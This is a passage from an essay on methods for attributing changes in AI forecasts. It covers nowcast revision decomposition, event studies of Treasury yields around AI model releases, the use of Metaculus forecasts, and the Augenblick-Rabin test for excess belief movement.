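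Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, come closer to the question of what drives AI, though they don't use a shock model. They assume that output depends on computing capital K and researchers L:

Y = A·K<sup>0.2</sup>·L<sup>0.8</sup>

The formula implies that when computing power doubles every two years, its contribution to output doubles every ten. This matches the growth of papers and patents, but the benchmark-based measures doubled about every three years. Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponent of 0.2 from the share of research organizations' output that doesn't go to wages, rather than estimating it from AI progress, because they had too little data to estimate much. Their own index of AI performance has only 14 yearly observations.

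A shock model would need far more data. With three series and four quarters of history, each equation has 13 numbers to estimate. There are 15 quarters from the start of 2023 to the autumn of 2026, but the first four serve only as history, so 11 are left for the estimates. Evgenidis and Fasianos had 102 quarters for their instrument. A smaller model, or one that starts from strong prior beliefs about the coefficients, could produce an answer for AI, but that answer would come largely from the simplifications or the beliefs.

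Revisions and structural breaks add to the problems of a short record. When METR changed its time-horizon test, the measured trend became steeper for the same models, and an analyst who joined the old scores to the new ones would find an algorithm shock that never happened. Structural breaks cause a different error, because the method assumes constant coefficients. If reasoning models permanently doubled the index's growth from 3 points a quarter to 6, a shock model estimated on the earlier years would keep forecasting too little growth and record a positive shock every quarter, even though a movement that repeats every quarter is predictable and therefore not a shock.

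### Attributing a revision to data releases

Some forecasting models can show exactly which piece of data moved a forecast. Economists who estimate the current quarter's output before the official figure appears call their estimate a nowcast, and they update it whenever a new statistic comes out. Marta Bańbura and Michele Modugno developed a way to split each update among the statistics behind it:

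revision = sum of [weight × (published value − value the model expected)]

The weight depends on how closely the statistic follows the quantity of interest and how noisy it is. The same method could explain a revised forecast of a capability index. With invented numbers:

| Release | Expected | Published | Weight | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 50 | 54 | 0.5 | +2 |
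| Chip shipments | 100 | 95 | 0.2 | −1 |
| AI company revenue | 40 | 40 | 0.3 | 0 |

The forecast rises by 1 point. Revenue growth, however fast, contributes nothing to that rise because the model had already predicted it. Wiblin made the same judgment informally when he didn't change his forecast after the time horizon kept doubling on schedule.

The method also handles overlapping reports sensibly. Suppose two equally reliable reports both show a speed-up 2 points above what a forecaster expected, each with an error as large as the forecaster's own uncertainty. If they arrive together, each raises the forecast by 0.67. If one arrives six weeks earlier, it raises the forecast by 1, and the second adds only 0.33 because the forecaster now expects most of what it contains. The total is 1.33 either way. Anthropic's own speed-up figures and METR's later report are a real example.

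To use the method, a forecaster needs a model that predicts every release in advance, and must separate the effect of new data from the effect of changes to the model. The April and August updates from the AI Futures Project combined new data with model changes. The method can show that a benchmark score raised the forecast by 2 points, but not whether compute or algorithms raised the score.

### Bond yields around model releases

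An event study doesn't require a model of the whole economy. The researcher picks a moment when news arrived and compares a price just before it with the price just after. The difference measures the effect of the news if the window between the two prices is narrow, traders didn't expect the news, and nothing else important happened in that window.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) applied this method to US government bonds in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* In standard theory, long-term interest rates should rise if people expect AI to make everyone much richer or to kill everyone, because people save less when they expect to be rich or don't expect to live to use their savings. But yields fell across 15 model releases in 2023 and 2024. For most of the bonds, the median fall was more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after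 it.

In a July 2026 revision, Andrews and Farboodi extended the study to 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields fell again. To see whether chance could explain this, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, and repeated the calculation for each set. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, they found a p-value of 0.039, meaning that random dates would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time. With windows of 30 days on each side, the p-value was 0.132. A second test, which doesn't assume that companies choose release dates at random, gave p-values of 0.080 for the shorter window and 0.150 for the longer one. The evidence is fairly good for the shorter window and weak for the longer one.

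They also sorted the releases by how the Metaculus forecast moved. For 17 releases, the median date for general AI moved earlier, and for the other 13 it moved later. Yields fell significantly only around the first group. Over the shorter window, the changes in ten-year yields and in the Metaculus date had a rank correlation of 0.50, so yields tended to fall most when the date moved earlier by the most. This is the best evidence that AI news was involved, since ordinary economic news is unlikely to move a forecast of general AI. But over the longer window, the correlation was only 0.15.

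The study meets the three conditions only in part. Each window runs from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, which is about six weeks. There were 16 releases in 2025, so an average trading day that year fell within about two windows. Andrews and Farboodi separate the overlapping effects by assuming that they add up and that every release has the same effect. The releases also weren't complete surprises. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 days beforehand, perhaps because outside testers already had some of the models. Other news could also have affected yields. For example, GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Dropping any one date changes the results little, but dropping certain sets of two or three removes their statistical significance.

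A narrower window would exclude more of the other news, but traders can take time to understand a model. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, mentions that shares in the chip company Nvidia plunged on January 27, 2025, and that observers attributed the fall to a DeepSeek model released a week earlier. A three-day window around the release would have missed the fall.

Björkegren's own results make the yield changes harder to explain. He studied 47 models, including 23 with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Thirty-year yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones, so the average over all releases was close to zero. Metaculus forecasts moved similarly for both kinds. If yields were responding only to faster AI progress, they should have moved in the same direction for both kinds too. He also found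 no meaningful difference in yields between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, which conflicts with the later result from Andrews and Farboodi.

The choice of models may account for some of this disagreement. Andrews and Farboodi report similar results when they add Meta and DeepSeek, two developers of open models, but Björkegren also includes Alibaba, Mistral and the open models from Google and OpenAI. Both studies find the fall around closed releases, but the rise around open ones is less certain because Björkegren could not distinguish it from the general trend in several checks.

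### What the fall in yields might mean

Even if the releases did cause the fall, researchers disagree about what investors learned. In the simple model that Andrews and Farboodi use, the average release lowered expected growth in consumption by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or an end to scarcity) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. They find these figures surprisingly large and discuss several alternatives:

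- **Unequal gains.** Caleb Maresca argues that AI may enrich shareholders while the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to become poorer. Yields could then fall even as expected growth rises.
- **More saving.** Ricardo Caballero's model has AI profits going to wealthy households, which save much of what they gain and so push interest rates down.
- **Safer government debt.** Faster growth would raise tax revenue more than spending, so the government would be more likely to repay its debts in full.

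Hanno Lustig makes the last argument with Kung and Paron in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt and lower yields by about 70 basis points. They put the fall in yields around 17 releases at 9.0 basis points over fifteen days, which would correspond to about 0.01 percentage points of extra growth per release. The same fall in yields can therefore imply a substantial loss of expected growth in one model and a tiny gain in another. Kung and Paron also find a fall of 6.6 basis points within three days, which is harder to attribute to unrelated news than a change over six weeks.

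Andrews and Farboodi have some evidence against this explanation. The price of insurance against a government default hardly moved around the releases, when it should have fallen if American debt had become safer. Their data don't let them choose between the other explanations. The event study is therefore much better evidence that long-term yields fell around major closed releases than it is for any claim about what investors now expect from AI.

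### Do forecasting platforms meet the same conditions?

Metaculus forecasts concern AI directly, so they avoid the problem of interpreting a bond yield, but they meet the conditions for an event study less well than bond prices do. A bond trader who reacts late loses money, whereas a Metaculus forecaster can leave an old answer unchanged for weeks. Andrews and Farboodi expected these slower reactions and measured the change in the Metaculus date over 15 trading days on each side of a release, so the change can also reflect other news from that period.

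The effects of releases only days apart are then almost impossible to separate. Claude Opus 4.1 came out on August 5, 2025, and GPT-5 two days later, so their windows overlap except for two days at each end. Any change in the Metaculus date during those weeks could be due to either model, or to something else. The group of forecasters can also change during a window, causing the same composition effects that complicate expert surveys.

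The apparent effect of a release also depends on the forecasting question, and even its direction can differ. Around the 13 releases that pushed back the forecast date for general AI, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by 0.5 points on average. By late 2023, that probability was above 95% and had little room to rise, so its lack of movement after later releases is almost no evidence about their effect.

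Metaculus could get closer to a real event study by asking a fixed group of forecasters for their probabilities just before a release and again a day later. Using the same people would rule out changes in who is forecasting, and the short interval would exclude most other news. The change in their probabilities would still reflect only what surprised them about the release, since they would already have allowed for a release they knew was coming.

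### Are the swings too large to be news?

A forecast that jumps up and then back down looks like an overreaction, but good reasoning can produce the same path. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, devised a test that doesn't require knowing what news arrived. It compares two quantities for a yes-or-no event with probability p:

- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p.
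- Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero once the answer is certain.

On average, a rational forecaster's movement equals the reduction in uncertainty. The reason is that such a forecaster can't expect to revise in a particular direction, because a foreseeable revision is one to make now. If p<sub>0</sub> is today's probability and p<sub>1</sub> tomorrow's, the average of p<sub>1</sub> must therefore be p<sub>0</sub>. It follows that:

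average of (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)<sup>2</sup> = average of p<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> − p<sub>0</sub><sup>2</sup>

average fall in p(1 − p) = average of p<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> − p<sub>0</sub><sup>2</sup>

The two right-hand sides are identical, and the same holds when the steps of a longer path are added up.

Suppose someone's probability that AI will reach a milestone by 2030 goes from 0.2 to 0.6 and then to 0.3.

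| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | 0.4<sup>2</sup> + 0.3<sup>2</sup> | 0.25 |
| Uncertainty at the start | 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Uncertainty at the end | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Reduction in uncertainty | 0.16 − 0.21 | −0.05 |
| Excess movement | 0.25 − (−0.05) | 0.30 |

The forecaster has moved a great deal and is now less certain than before. Even over a full path from 0.2 to a final answer, movement should average only 0.16, and here it has already reached 0.25.

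But the equality holds only on average, and a single path can be far from it. Suppose a rational forecaster starts at 0.2 and revises in many small steps until the answer is known. The chance that the probability ever reaches 0.6 is 0.2 / 0.6, or one in three. From there, the chance that it falls to 0.3 before it reaches 1 is 0.4 / 0.7, or 57%. So almost one rational path in five (19%) climbs to 0.6 and then falls back to 0.3. Such a path alone gives little reason to think the forecaster overreacted.

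With many questions, the analyst can average the excess movement and test whether it differs from zero by more than chance would explain. A positive average still doesn't prove overreaction, because the starting probabilities may have been wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to events that happen half the time, and doesn't revise until the answers are known. The movement is 0.64 when the event happens and 0.04 when it doesn't, an average of 0.34, while uncertainty falls by only 0.16. The forecasts therefore show excess movement even though none of the revisions was unnecessary. Forecasters in 2025 underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks, so some excess movement in their forecasts would be unsurprising.

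Overreaction and underreaction can also cancel out. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in experiments, betting markets and financial markets that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If AI forecasters do the same, they revise too much after each minor model release and too little after something like METR's report on Anthropic. Their average excess movement could then be close to zero.

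A good test therefore needs many questions that depend on different news. AI forecasts are poorly suited to this because the same few releases and reports move most of them.
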